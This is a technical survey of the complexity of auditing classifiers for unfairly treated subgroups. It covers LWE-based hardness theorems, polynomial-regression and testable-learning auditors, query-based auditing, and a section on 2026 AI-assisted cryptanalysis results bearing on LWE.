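With a sparse secret, the hidden disparity shrinks very slowly as the number of attributes grows. Halving it requires raising the number of attributes to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Still, the disparities in these constructions eventually fall below any fixed tolerance, such as 0.02. The theorems therefore do not show that a disparity of constant size can stay hidden when the attributes are Gaussian, although even a nearly maximal disparity can stay hidden on arbitrary data.

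The theorems also give no usable figure for a data set with 20 attributes. If the constant is 1, the additive bound of 1/√(log d) is 0.58 for d = 20, more than twice the largest possible unfairness of 0.25. The bound stays above 0.25 until d reaches about 8.9 million. The bound on running time is just as uninformative, since for an error of 1/log d and d = 20 it rules out running times of at most about 8,000 steps.

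A computer can also quickly solve the underlying cryptographic problem, LWE, with 20 unknowns, while the smallest version of the encryption standard ML-KEM uses 512. This does not show that audits with 20 attributes are easy, because the proofs show how to turn an auditor into an algorithm for LWE, but not the reverse.

### "No nontrivial auditing" and the approximation scheme

Hsu and colleagues state in their abstract that no polynomial-time algorithm "can guarantee any nontrivial auditing" for general halfspaces on Gaussian data. They also present a polynomial-time approximation scheme for auditing homogeneous halfspaces on Gaussian data. Huang and Juba have since proved the same hardness for homogeneous halfspaces, so the difference between the two classes can no longer explain the contrast between these results, as it could seem to in 2024.

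The two results are consistent because they concern different guarantees. For each fixed ε, the scheme finds a group whose unfairness is within about ε of opt, in time polynomial in d. The power of d grows as ε shrinks, so if ε falls as d rises, for example as 1/log d, the running time is no longer polynomial. The additive theorem excludes only errors that shrink in this way.

"Nontrivial" has to mean a guarantee that covers every positive value of opt, however small. The scheme has no such guarantee, because an additive guarantee is vacuous when opt is below ε. The scheme can rule out large disparities over homogeneous halfspaces but not small ones.

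### Checking a group and proving fairness

Once someone has named an unfair group, it is quick to check. A claim of fairness covers every halfspace, and nobody knows of a comparably short proof that works for fair models in general. Checking every way that halfspaces can divide the sample would establish fairness on that sample, but there are far too many to go through. Similarly, one assignment that satisfies every constraint of a logical puzzle proves that the puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows of a short proof, in general, that a puzzle has none.

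Software for mixed-integer programming, which searches for the best solution under constraints, can skip much of such a list. Hsu and colleagues warn against treating its failure to find an unfair group as proof that there is none, because rounding errors and the rules these programs use to discard possibilities can make them wrongly report that no solution exists. Making such a program both fast and reliable in ruling out solutions was still a research problem when they wrote.

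The hardness theorems show that an efficient auditor cannot always decide from the records alone whether a model is fair. They do not rule out short proofs of fairness, and someone with more time or information might be able to supply one that is quick to check. For example, a lender that really decides by coin flip could show the auditor its code. Without such evidence, an efficient auditor may find no unfair group at either the coin-flip lender or the banded one, and so have no grounds for treating them differently.

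### Why cryptographers believe LWE is hard

The bounds on Gaussian data all assume that LWE is hard. Regev supported this assumption by showing that an efficient algorithm for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest non-zero vector in any lattice to within a polynomial factor. In 2009 Chris Peikert gave a reduction that does not need a quantum computer, but its basic form requires a modulus q that grows exponentially with d. Huang and Juba note that the fastest known algorithm for the lattice problem takes time 2^(O(d)), and that disproving the assumption would be a significant breakthrough.

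Encryption provides further evidence. The US standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, rest on Module-LWE, a version of LWE whose coefficients have an algebraic structure that makes the schemes more efficient. Most web servers and browsers support ML-KEM, and Signal and iMessage use it too, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026).

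The audit theorems assume that plain LWE, without this structure, is hard. An algorithm for plain LWE would also solve Module-LWE given enough data, because one equation from each structured block is an ordinary LWE equation. But an attack on Module-LWE may depend on the structure and fail against plain LWE.

For years, the best attacks on Module-LWE made no use of its structure, so the designers of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, analysed the hardness of Module-LWE "as an LWE problem" (quoted in the cr.yp.to blog, 2026). Efforts to break the standards have therefore also tested plain LWE. The test is inexact because an encryption key reveals a limited number of equations, while the audit theorems assume that LWE stays hard even with up to 2^(d^β) of them.

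### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. An Anthropic researcher had developed the attack with the model Mythos Preview. The attack does not affect LWE, which involves solving noisy equations. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that HAWK relies on a different problem, the module Lattice Isomorphism Problem, which involves finding a hidden rotation between two lattices.

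Anthropic's results of November 2026 include a quantum algorithm for some structured versions of LWE (Cryptography Incident Review Group, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, 2026). If n measures the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed, the algorithm takes time n^(O(log n)). This is far below 2^(n^β) for large n, so the sub-exponential assumption fails for these versions of LWE against quantum computers. If the audit theorems had relied on one of these versions, they would now hold only for auditors without a quantum computer.

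Plain LWE is unaffected. Anthropic found no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no faster classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. The Cryptography Incident Review Group considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure, and says some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen their theoretical foundations. The new algorithm is impractical even against the structured standards, since it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations for the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

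Another line of attack became possible in October 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving certain logical puzzles takes time exponential in the number of variables. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, applies the new algorithm to structured LWE with secrets made of zeros and ones. With the other parameters fixed, the attack takes time 2^(O(n/√log n)).

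The assumption behind the audit theorems allows an attack that fast, because it excludes only running times of 2^(n^β) with β below 1, and n/√(log n) eventually exceeds every such n^β. The attack would therefore not contradict the assumption even if it worked equally well on plain LWE. The attack also has no practical use at present. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search for any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

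Other attacks either failed or had narrower targets. In August, Daniel Simon announced a quantum algorithm for lattice problems, but fprox's *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* reported that it contained critical errors. In the same month, Olejnik and Naskrecki's *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (2026) described using AI agents to break eight published constructions, most of them lattice-based. One was a voting protocol meant to let coerced voters hide how they had voted. Each flaw was in the construction, not in the underlying hardness assumption.

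### If LWE turned out to be easier

The multiplicative theorem requires a weaker assumption than the additive theorem, namely that LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm. Under that assumption alone, the hidden disparity could be as small as the values in the last column of the earlier table, but a 1/poly(d) fraction of it would still be large enough to detect with polynomially many records.

The additive theorem is more sensitive to faster LWE algorithms. Continuous LWE with a sparse secret of k non-zero entries is about as hard as ordinary LWE in k log d dimensions, ignoring smaller factors. If an algorithm could solve ordinary LWE in m dimensions in time 2^(√m), the problem in k log d dimensions would take time 2^(√(k log d)). This exceeds every polynomial in d only if k grows faster than log d, which makes the hidden disparity smaller than 1/log d. The proof would still rule out an additive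 error of 1/log^(1+c) d, but no longer 1/log^(1/2+c) d.

A polynomial-time algorithm for LWE would refute the assumption behind this proof that auditing Gaussian data is hard, but it would not provide an efficient auditor. An auditor would still need to find the hidden direction from yes/no decisions, which contain much less information than the remainders in continuous LWE.

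## Algorithms that work within the limits

The lower bounds for Gaussian data apply to additive errors that shrink as the number of attributes, d, grows. If the permitted error, ε, is fixed, an auditor can succeed in polynomial time using only a random sample. Hsu and colleagues gave the first such auditor, which covers homogeneous halfspaces and runs in time d^poly(1/ε), where the exponent is a polynomial in 1/ε.

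### The auditing algorithm, line by line

Their general algorithm uses the grid of group sizes described earlier. It needs a learner that takes a size μ and returns a halfspace containing a share μ of the population, with an error at most ε above the lowest error of any halfspace of that size. The auditor chooses the smallest and largest sizes to check, a and b, and the number of steps n. The algorithm then runs as follows:

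1. Draw one sample of people and record the model's decisions.
2. Make a second copy of the records with every decision reversed.
3. Set μ = a and set the best score so far to zero.
4. Run the learner for size μ on the original decisions, which gives a favoured group.
5. Run it again on the reversed decisions, which gives a disfavoured group.
6. Keep whichever group's acceptance rate is further from the overall rate.
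7. Multiply this gap by μ. If the result beats the best score so far, store the group and its score.
8. Increase μ by (b − a)/n and return to step 4, unless μ now exceeds b.
9. Return the stored group.

Step 3 of the printed pseudocode instead sets the initial best group to the set of people the model accepts, with a weight of 1. That group's score is then the model's rejection rate, which no group's unfairness can exceed, so step 7 would never replace the initial group. Starting from zero fixes the problem.

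Each call to the learner fails with probability at most δ/2n, so the probability that all the calls succeed is about 1 − δ. When they all succeed, the returned group's unfairness is within ε + 2(b − a)/n of the worst among groups in the chosen size range.

For homogeneous halfspaces on Gaussian data, the only possible subgroup size is 1/2, so the grid has one entry and the auditor calls the learner twice. Hsu and colleagues use the learner from *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021). Its error is at most (1 + τ) times the lowest possible error, plus ε, and it runs in time d^poly(1/τ) × poly(1/ε). Choosing a small τ makes this guarantee nearly additive. If τ = ε, the excess error is at most 1.5ε because the lowest error is at most 1/2, and this reduces the unfairness the auditor finds by at most 0.75ε.

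This learner first finds a rough halfspace and then refines it using people near its boundary. The refinement helps when some halfspace is nearly perfect, because τ can then stay fixed while ε shrinks. In an audit the best halfspace is often barely better than guessing, so τ has to shrink with ε, which puts 1/ε in the exponent of the running time.

### Polynomial regression

The underlying method is polynomial regression, an algorithm by Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio. It has four steps:

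- Code each acceptance as 1 and each rejection as −1.
- Choose a degree k and compute all products of up to k attributes for every person. For k = 2 and two attributes, these are x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², plus a constant.
- Find the weighted sum P of these products with the smallest average absolute difference from the coded decisions. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the number of products.
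- Choose the cutoff for P that gives the fewest errors, and predict acceptance for everyone above it.

The method works because a polynomial of modest degree can imitate a halfspace on Gaussian data. Let y be the coded decision, let f be 1 inside the best halfspace and −1 outside it, and let p be a polynomial of degree k with E|f − p| ≤ η. Since y and f differ by 2 wherever the halfspace errs,

E|y − P| ≤ E|y − p| ≤ E|y − f| + η = 2 err(f) + η.

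A cutoff drawn at random between −1 and 1 misclassifies a person with probability at most |y − P|/2, so some cutoff has error at most err(f) + η/2. If the model accepts half of all people, a drop of η/2 in accuracy corresponds to a drop of η/4 in detected unfairness.

For homogeneous halfspaces and odd k, the smallest possible η is close to 0.89/√(k + 2). To lose at most ε of unfairness, the auditor therefore needs a degree of about 0.05/ε², which gives the exponent of order 1/ε². Diakonikolas and colleagues report that the original analysis gave 1/ε⁴ and that better polynomial approximations later lowered it. Tikhonov and Vasilyan note in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) that statistical query algorithms need time d^Ω(1/ε²), so the exponent is optimal for such algorithms up to a constant.

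### What the exponent costs with 20 attributes

For ε = 0.1 and d = 20, the formula d^(1/ε²) greatly overstates the computation required. It gives 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, but a polynomial of degree 100 in 20 variables has only about 3 × 10²² coefficients. The constant in front of 1/ε² is also well below 1. The best cubic approximation to a homogeneous halfspace has η = 0.40, so degree 3 is enough to come within 0.1 of the worst unfairness. A cubic in 20 variables has 1,771 coefficients.

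With so few attributes, the auditor could also try random directions. Two halfspaces of the same size whose directions differ by an angle θ disagree on at most a fraction θ/π of a Gaussian population, so their unfairness differs by at most θ/(2π). A halfspace 36 degrees from the most unfair one of the same size is therefore at most 0.1 less unfair. In 20 dimensions, about one random direction in 110,000 comes that close to the worst direction or its opposite, so 330,000 random directions will include one with 95 percent probability. Diakonikolas and colleagues likewise search a fixed grid exhaustively when the dimension d is small compared with 1/ε⁶.

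The table gives the resources both methods need when the model accepts half of all people and d = 20. The regression columns apply to homogeneous halfspaces.

| Maximum loss of unfairness | Degree of polynomial | Coefficients | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1 | 21 | 5,000 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 1,771 | 330,000 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.02 | about 120 | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

Scoring one direction on 45,000 records takes about a million operations. At ten trillion operations per second, a random search with an error of 0.05 takes a little over two hours, and one with an error of 0.02 takes about 6,000 years. Sorting people by their score along each direction gives the unfairness for every threshold at once, so the search also covers halfspaces of other sizes. Regression needs more records than coefficients, so 45,000 records are too few for it to reach an error of 0.05.

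Regression is more practical than random search when there are many attributes. With 100 attributes and an error of 0.1, a cubic has 176,851 coefficients to fit, while random search would need to try about 2 × 10²⁴ directions.

The cryptographic lower bound has an exponent of about 1/(ε² log d), which is smaller than the upper bound's by a factor of log d. At ε = 0.1 and d = 20, this exponent is about 33, so the lower bound would be about 20³³, or 10⁴³, steps if the constants were 1. The random search takes only about 3 × 10¹¹ steps, but the theorem does not cover this case because it requires 1/(ε² log d) to be at most a small fraction of d.

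### Certifying fairness without naming a halfspace

A proper learner for halfspaces always returns a halfspace. Polynomial regression is an improper learner, so its output need not be a halfspace. The people for whom the polynomial P exceeds the cutoff can occupy a curved region or several separate regions.

Like the weighted votes that boosting produces, such an output can still certify fairness. Suppose the model accepts half of all people, the regression loses at most ε of unfairness, and its rule matches a fraction q of fresh decisions. Then

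opt ≤ (q − 1/2)/2 + ε.

If a cubic rule matches 52 percent of decisions, opt is at most 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, apart from sampling error. The auditor can therefore rule out any larger disparity over homogeneous halfspaces without checking individual halfspaces.

A high q is less informative. Consider a lender that accepts applicants whose two standardised scores x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. The polynomial x₁x₂ predicts every decision, and the group x₁x₂ > 0 has the maximum unfairness of 0.25. But the worst halfspace, x₁ + x₂ > 0.95, has an unfairness of only 0.0625. The regression shows that the lender treats some group very differently, but the bound on opt exceeds 0.25 and the polynomial does not identify which halfspace to report.

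### Learners that return a halfspace

Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first efficient proper learner for this problem. It uses a polynomial to decide where to look and then searches for a halfspace directly:

- Fit a polynomial P of degree about 1/ε⁴ to the decisions by least squares.
- Compute the matrix M = E[∇P ∇Pᵀ], where ∇P is the gradient of P. For a direction v, vᵀMv measures how much P changes along v.
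- Keep the eigenvectors of M with eigenvalues of at least about ε². They span a space of at most about 1/ε⁶ dimensions, however large d is.
- Try a fine grid of directions in this space, with a grid of thresholds for each, and return the halfspace that makes the fewest errors on fresh data.

Discarding the directions along which P barely changes does no harm. If the best halfspace depended usefully on one of them, adding a small multiple of another low-degree polynomial to P would improve the fit, which is impossible because P is already the best fit. For the lender that compares signs, P changes only with x₁ and x₂, so the search takes place in a plane even with a thousand attributes, and it finds x₁ + x₂ > 0.95.

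The total time is d^O(1/ε⁴) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε⁶). Tikhonov and Vasilyan reduced this to d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5), so the dependence on d matches that of the best improper learner. They replaced least squares with logistic loss, which allows a polynomial of degree about 1/ε², and added a penalty for P varying in many directions.

If the constants are 1 and ε = 0.1, narrowing the search saves work only when the number of attributes, d, exceeds a million for the 2021 learner or about 300 for the 2026 learner. With 20 attributes, both learners amount to searching all directions.

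### Auditing halfspaces of every size

Hsu and colleagues restrict their scheme to homogeneous halfspaces because, they write, no known method learns general halfspaces with "additive error better than a constant", even on Gaussian data. This claim is consistent with the lower bounds if it refers to polynomial-time algorithms whose error tends to zero as d grows. The claim does not rule out auditing general halfspaces with a fixed error such as 0.05.

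The proper learner described above, from the 2021 paper, is already suitable. The paper's main theorem, which covers this learner, allows halfspaces with any threshold and makes no assumption about the labels. So if the model accepts half of all people, a single run with error ε finds a group within ε/2 of opt, without a grid over sizes. Hsu and colleagues use the paper's approximation scheme instead, which requires homogeneous halfspaces.

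For other models, the auditor can first balance the labels by random relabelling, as in the earlier example of the lender that accepts 5 percent of applicants. This leaves the attributes Gaussian. If the model accepts a share p of people, with p below 1/2, relabelling divides every group's unfairness by 2(1 − p). A learning error of ε then reduces the unfairness the auditor detects by (1 − p)ε, which is less than ε. If p is above 1/2, the auditor swaps the roles of acceptance and rejection.

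With Tikhonov and Vasilyan's learner, auditing takes time d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5) for halfspaces of every size. Neither paper states this result, but it follows from the learner's theorem and the identity between accuracy and unfairness. The lower bounds still apply when ε shrinks with d.

### Checking the data before trusting the verdict

Real attributes are not Gaussian. Many are yes/no, and income has a long upper tail. Certificates of unfairness remain valid on any distribution, but a verdict of "fair" is reliable only if the learner came close to the best halfspace. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, point out that a user can measure the error of the learner's rule but not the lowest error in the class. A rule with 48 percent error may be the best available, or the learner may have missed one with 30 percent error.

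No finite sample can establish that data are Gaussian. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a distribution that draws only from a fixed, finite list of far more than m² Gaussian points. A sample of m points from this list will probably contain no repeats, so it will look exactly Gaussian even though the distribution is not. For d yes/no attributes, checking that all combinations are equally common takes on the order of 2^(d/2)/ε² records, or about 10¹⁷ for d = 100 and ε = 0.1.

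Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed checking only what the learner needs. Their tester-learner pair either returns a rule or declines, and it must meet two conditions:

- Whatever the distribution, it is unlikely to return a rule whose error is more than ε above the lowest in the class.
- If the attributes really have the assumed distribution, it is unlikely to decline.

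An auditor built on such a pair can identify an unfair group, certify that no halfspace has a large disparity, or return no verdict. Hsu and colleagues answer the objection by citing this approach.

For halfspaces, the tester compares the sample's moments with those of the Gaussian distribution. Moments are averages of products of attributes, such as the averages of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₁⁴. If all moments up to some degree are close enough, the learner runs polynomial regression. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan showed that halfspaces have good polynomial approximations on any sample that passes this test. Their tester and learner together take time d^Õ(1/ε⁴), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

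Gollakota and colleagues lowered this to d^Õ(1/ε²), about the same as learning without a test. For each halfspace, they use two polynomials, one never above the membership function f and one never below it, with a small average distance between them under the Gaussian distribution. The average of a polynomial depends only on moments, so this distance is also small on any sample with matching moments. Since f lies between the two polynomials, both are close to f on average over the sample. A single polynomial that is close to f on average under the Gaussian would not be enough, because it could be badly wrong in a region that is rare under the Gaussian but common in the sample.

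The method also works for yes/no attributes that behave like independent fair coins, and for many continuous distributions whose tails fall off quickly enough, but the tester must be given the moments of the distribution it is checking against. If a characteristic occurs in 5 percent of people, its average is 0.05 rather than 0.5, and the data immediately fail a test for fair coins. An exponentially distributed income, rescaled to variance 1, has a fourth central moment of 9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Taking logarithms of income may help, but these testers would still reject many real data sets.

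Most testable learners are improper, because they return the polynomial. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, obtained a proper one for halfspaces by letting the learner choose inputs and query their labels. With only random samples, their proper learner guarantees an error of at most three times that of the best halfspace, plus ε. If the best halfspace has an error of 44 percent, this bound exceeds 100 percent and guarantees nothing. An auditor with only a sample can still use the polynomial to certify fairness and a proper learner to look for an unfair halfspace to report. If the polynomial fits well but the search finds no unfair halfspace, the audit is inconclusive.

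Bun and colleagues also show how a testable learner can compare two populations, which makes it possible to audit a model from the records of accepted people alone. Unfairness can be written as

u(g) = Pr(accept) × |Pr(g | accept) − Pr(g)|.

An auditor who knows the overall acceptance rate and the distribution of applicants' attributes can mix equal numbers of accepted people, labelled 1, and simulated applicants, labelled 0. The lowest error of any halfspace g on this mixture is 1/2 minus half the largest difference between Pr(g | accept), the share of accepted people in g, and Pr(g), the share of all applicants in g. If the learner declines to answer, the accepted people differ from the applicants in some way, but every halfspace may still contain the same share of both groups.

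Other tester-learners are faster, but their guarantees are too weak for an audit. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) describes the problem of achieving the lowest error plus ε as essentially resolved, since the running time matches known hardness results. That paper and *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) therefore present faster algorithms with weaker error guarantees, such as a constant multiple of the lowest error. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) allows any threshold but assumes Massart noise, in which every label follows one halfspace except for random flips, each with a probability below one half. The banded model violates this assumption because it reverses whole bands of decisions with certainty.

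Halfspaces on Gaussian data are a favourable case, because adding a test can require far more time or queries in other settings. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that for convex sets on Gaussian data, any tester-learner pair needs time 2^Ω(d), although ordinary learning takes only d^Õ(√d) for a fixed error. In *Testable Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when checking whether a function of d yes/no attributes is monotone, meaning that raising an attribute never lowers the output. About √d queries are enough if the attributes are known to be uniform, but an algorithm that must either abstain or be correct on every distribution needs a number of queries exponential in roughly d^(1/4).

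### Linear weights instead of a threshold

The auditor can make the search easier by changing what counts as a group. The simplest change is to drop the threshold and measure the covariance between the decision A and a weighted sum v = w·x, where w has length 1. If the attributes are standardised and uncorrelated, the best weight for each attribute is proportional to its covariance with the decision. The auditor can compute the exact optimum in one pass through the data.

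This covariance is related to the unfairness of halfspaces by

Cov(v, A) = ∫ Cov(1[v > t], A) dt,

where 1[v > t] equals 1 for people whose score exceeds t and 0 for others. The linear measure adds up the signed disparities at all thresholds. A large value therefore guarantees an unfairly treated halfspace. On Gaussian data, thresholds beyond ±3 contribute almost nothing, so a covariance of 0.12 implies that some threshold between −3 and 3 has an unfairness of about 0.02 or more.

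A value of zero guarantees much less, because disparities with opposite signs cancel. Suppose a lender accepts applicants with scores between 0 and 1.18 or below −1.18, and rejects everyone else. It accepts 76 percent of people with positive scores and 24 percent of those with negative scores. The unfairness of v > 0 is 0.13, more than half the maximum, but the correlation between score and decision is zero because opposite disparities at extreme thresholds offset the disparity at t = 0.

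On Gaussian data, linear weights can miss an unfairness of at most 0.13 in how a balanced model treats a homogeneous halfspace. Above that level, the model's decisions must correlate with some linear score. The first row of the cost table reflects the same limit and shows that regression with absolute loss has a guarantee on Gaussian data, but only for very large disparities.

### Smoothed groups and margins

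A smoothed group has a gradual boundary: a person with score v counts as a member with probability Φ((v − t)/σ), where t is the threshold, σ sets the width of the boundary, and Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. Kou and Meka's method for yes/no data follows the same idea by flipping attributes at random. On Gaussian data, a gradual boundary is much easier to approximate with a polynomial than a sharp one. The required degree is of order log(1/ε)/σ², so it grows only logarithmically as the allowed error ε shrinks.

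For σ = 0.5, degree 27 is enough to come within 0.01 of the most unfairly treated smoothed group, compared with about 490 for sharp halfspaces. If σ is fixed, reaching an additive error of 1/log d takes time d^O(log log d). For large enough d, this is less than the lower bound of d^(log^β d), for every β below 1, for exact halfspaces, because smoothed groups are an easier benchmark.

The drawback of smoothing is that some disparities shrink or vanish. If a lender accepts everyone with a positive score, smoothing with σ = 0.1 reduces the group's unfairness from 0.25 to 0.234. For the banded lender with T = 0.3, unfairness falls from 0.015 to about 0.0014, because the blurred boundary spans most of a band. A smoothed audit therefore keeps only the disparities that persist across a range of scores, not those that depend on exactly where the boundary lies.

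A margin is a stricter way to discount people near the boundary. The auditor chooses a distance m and counts everyone within m of the boundary as evidence against a disparity. The polynomial can then approximate any curve that rises from −1 to 1 inside this strip, so on Gaussian data the required degree is of order log²(1/ε)/m². When t = 0 and m = 0.1, the strip contains 8 percent of the population. The score for the lender that accepts all positive scores falls from 0.25 to 0.21, and the banded lender's disparity disappears.

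Gaussian data have no natural gap at the boundary, so the margin always excludes some people. A lender that mistreats applicants just over a legal age limit, but not older ones, could pass an audit that uses a wide margin. On arbitrary data, a margin may not make the search easy, because Daniely's lower bound for statistical queries holds even when nearly everyone lies clearly on one side or the other of the hidden boundary.

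## What query access to the model changes

The hardness results on Gaussian data concern an auditor who sees only a random sample of people and the decisions they received. Many auditors can also test the model on inputs they choose. A regulator with access to a lender's scoring system, for example, can submit an invented applicant, read the decision, change one detail and submit the applicant again. Learning theorists call each submission a membership query, because the answer shows whether the input belongs to the set the model accepts. With queries, the banded model is no longer hard to audit, and audits on Gaussian data are faster, but queries do not help an auditor who must handle every possible population.

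### Arbitrary populations

In 1994 Kearns, Schapire and Sellie conjectured that membership queries do not help agnostic learning. In *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, Feldman (2009) proved this for algorithms that must work on every distribution, by converting any such algorithm into one that needs only random examples and little extra time.

The same conversion works for audits. It takes a random sample of people, treats the sample as the whole population, and runs the query auditor on it. A query about someone in the sample returns the recorded decision, and a query about an invented person returns an arbitrary answer, such as "reject". The arbitrary answers don't affect unfairness, which depends only on decisions about people in the population. Because its guarantee covers every population and every model, the auditor must find a group that is treated nearly as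 badly as any in the sample. If the sample is large enough, that group is also treated nearly as badly as any in the real population.

An efficient query auditor for halfspaces on arbitrary data would therefore give an efficient auditor that needs only a sample. The worst-case results of Daniely and Tiegel rule out an efficient sample-only auditor, so they also rule out an efficient query auditor.

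### Known populations

The conversion fails for an auditor whose guarantee covers only one distribution, such as a Gaussian, because a finite sample does not have exactly that distribution. Queries can then make a large difference. Feldman showed that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), an algorithm with queries can efficiently learn a class of rules over independent, evenly split yes/no attributes that no algorithm can efficiently learn from random examples alone. The result needs some assumption of this kind, because proving it without one would also prove that P ≠ NP.

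Parity rules are a more natural example. A parity rule accepts a person who has an odd number of the attributes on a secret list. Suppose a model follows such a rule but reverses 10 percent of its decisions at random. Finding the list from random examples is LWE with a modulus of 2, and the fastest known algorithm takes time 2^(O(n/log n)) for n attributes. An auditor with query access can submit a random applicant, flip one attribute and resubmit. The two decisions should differ exactly when the attribute is on the list. At most 20 percent of pairs contain a reversed decision, so a majority vote over a few dozen pairs gives the answer. An algorithm that Goldreich and Levin published in 1989 succeeds even when the parity rule predicts the model's decisions barely better than guessing.

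### Finding the bands one attribute at a time

A similar technique defeats the banded model, which accepts and rejects people in alternating bands of width T/2 along a secret direction s. Raising attribute i by one unit changes the score s·x by s_i. If the auditor changes only that attribute, the decision therefore flips at regular intervals of

Δ_i = T/(2|s_i|).

The squares of the weights sum to 1, so the intervals determine both the period and the size of every weight:

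T = 2/√(1/Δ₁² + … + 1/Δ_d²) and |s_i| = T/(2Δ_i).

For example, if decisions flip every 0.25 units along one of two attributes and every 0.1875 units along the other, the formula gives T = 0.3 and weights of size 0.6 and 0.8.

The same queries also give the signs of the weights. If the starting applicant is a third of the way up a band, raising an attribute with a positive weight flips the decision after two thirds of its interval, and raising one with a negative weight flips it after one third. Attributes that flip the decision at the same fraction of their intervals therefore have weights of the same sign. Only the overall sign remains unknown, which does not matter because a group and its complement have the same unfairness.

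With 18 equally weighted attributes and T = 0.3, the procedure takes about 500 queries. For each attribute, the auditor moves up and down from the starting value in steps of 0.1, which are too short to skip a band, until the decision flips. The auditor then halves the last step ten times to locate each edge to within 0.0001. The resulting direction is within about 0.02 degrees of s, close enough to confirm the disparity on a random sample. If an attribute's weight is near zero, the auditor can raise the attribute by one unit and measure how far the edge along another attribute moves.

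In a random sample of 45,000 people with 18 Gaussian attributes, by contrast, even the two most similar people are about 1.3 units apart and usually differ in every attribute.

### A query learner for any model

The procedure above works only if the auditor suspects bands. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries*, gave a learner for Gaussian data that assumes nothing about the model. It has four steps:

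- Choose a random person x and submit many slightly altered copies, √(1 − ρ²)x + ρz, where z is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is small.
- Average the vectors z, counting each as positive if the model accepts the copy and negative if it rejects it. The average points in the direction in which the acceptance rate near x rises fastest.
- Repeat this for many people, and use the results to find the few directions that most influence the decisions.
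- Try a large set of halfspaces whose directions are combinations of these few, and return the one that best fits a random sample.

Averaging over altered copies blurs the model and may erase narrow bands entirely, but it affects halfspaces much less. The correlation between a halfspace and the blurred decisions equals the correlation between a blurred halfspace and the actual decisions, and blurring a halfspace changes it only near its boundary. For a homogeneous halfspace, the measured unfairness changes by at most about 0.16ρ. An auditor can therefore use ρ = 0.1 to look for disparities of 0.1, but needs a smaller ρ to detect the banded lender's disparity of 0.015.

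The sample-based learner that returns a halfspace also looks for influential directions, but it has to fit a high-degree polynomial to find them, which takes time d^poly(1/ε). For 1,000 attributes and a maximum loss of 0.05 in unfairness, polynomial regression on a sample needs about 10⁴⁰ coefficients, and doubling the number of attributes multiplies that by about half a million. With queries, the total time is poly(d/ε) + 2^poly(1/ε), and the numbers of queries and random examples are both polynomial in d/ε. The power of d no longer grows as ε shrinks, so doubling the number of attributes multiplies the time by at most a fixed factor, whatever the value of ε.

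The term 2^poly(1/ε) can still be very large. Diakonikolas and colleagues bound the number of influential directions by a constant times 1/ε⁴. If the constant is 1, this bound is 10,000 for ε = 0.1. With 18 attributes, the theorem therefore guarantees no saving over searching all directions. A particular model may have far fewer influential directions, and the banded model has only one.

### What the learner implies for audits

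The paper's learning method becomes an auditing method if the last step computes each candidate halfspace's unfairness instead of its error. The model does not have to accept half of all people, because subtracting the acceptance rate from every decision leaves the influential directions unchanged. For a fixed additive error, the resulting query auditor is efficient on Gaussian data for halfspaces of every size.

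The LWE theorems do not rule out better query auditors, because queries expose the banded model. But Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if small-set expansion is hard, no efficient algorithm can estimate the lowest error of any homogeneous halfspace to within d⁻¹⁰, even with queries. Small-set expansion is the problem of deciding whether a large graph contains a small, nearly isolated cluster. The proof constructs a model whose covariance with the halfspace v·x > 0 is proportional to a degree-five polynomial in v, so finding the worst halfspace means maximising that polynomial over all directions. This would be no easier if the auditor had a complete description of the model.

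For 18 attributes, d⁻¹⁰ is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, which is less than one decision among everyone alive, so the additive limit has no practical importance. The limit on multiplicative guarantees is more serious. The worst unfairness in these models is tiny but still at least inverse-polynomial in d, and the polynomial is hard to maximise even approximately. So if small-set expansion is hard, then for any fixed fraction, such as half, no efficient query auditor can always find a homogeneous halfspace with at least that fraction of the worst unfairness.

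These results leave a wide range of additive errors unresolved. At an error of 1/log d, for example, the query learner's time bound exceeds every polynomial, but the hardness proof does not apply.

### Features the auditor cannot set

Queries reveal little when decisions depend on features outside the auditor's control. Suppose a lender ignores the protected attributes x and uses only a consumer score x′ that it buys from another company. Changing x on an application never changes the decision, so the model looks fair however the auditor queries it. But x′ may be closely related to x in the real population, and the lender may reject most members of some group.

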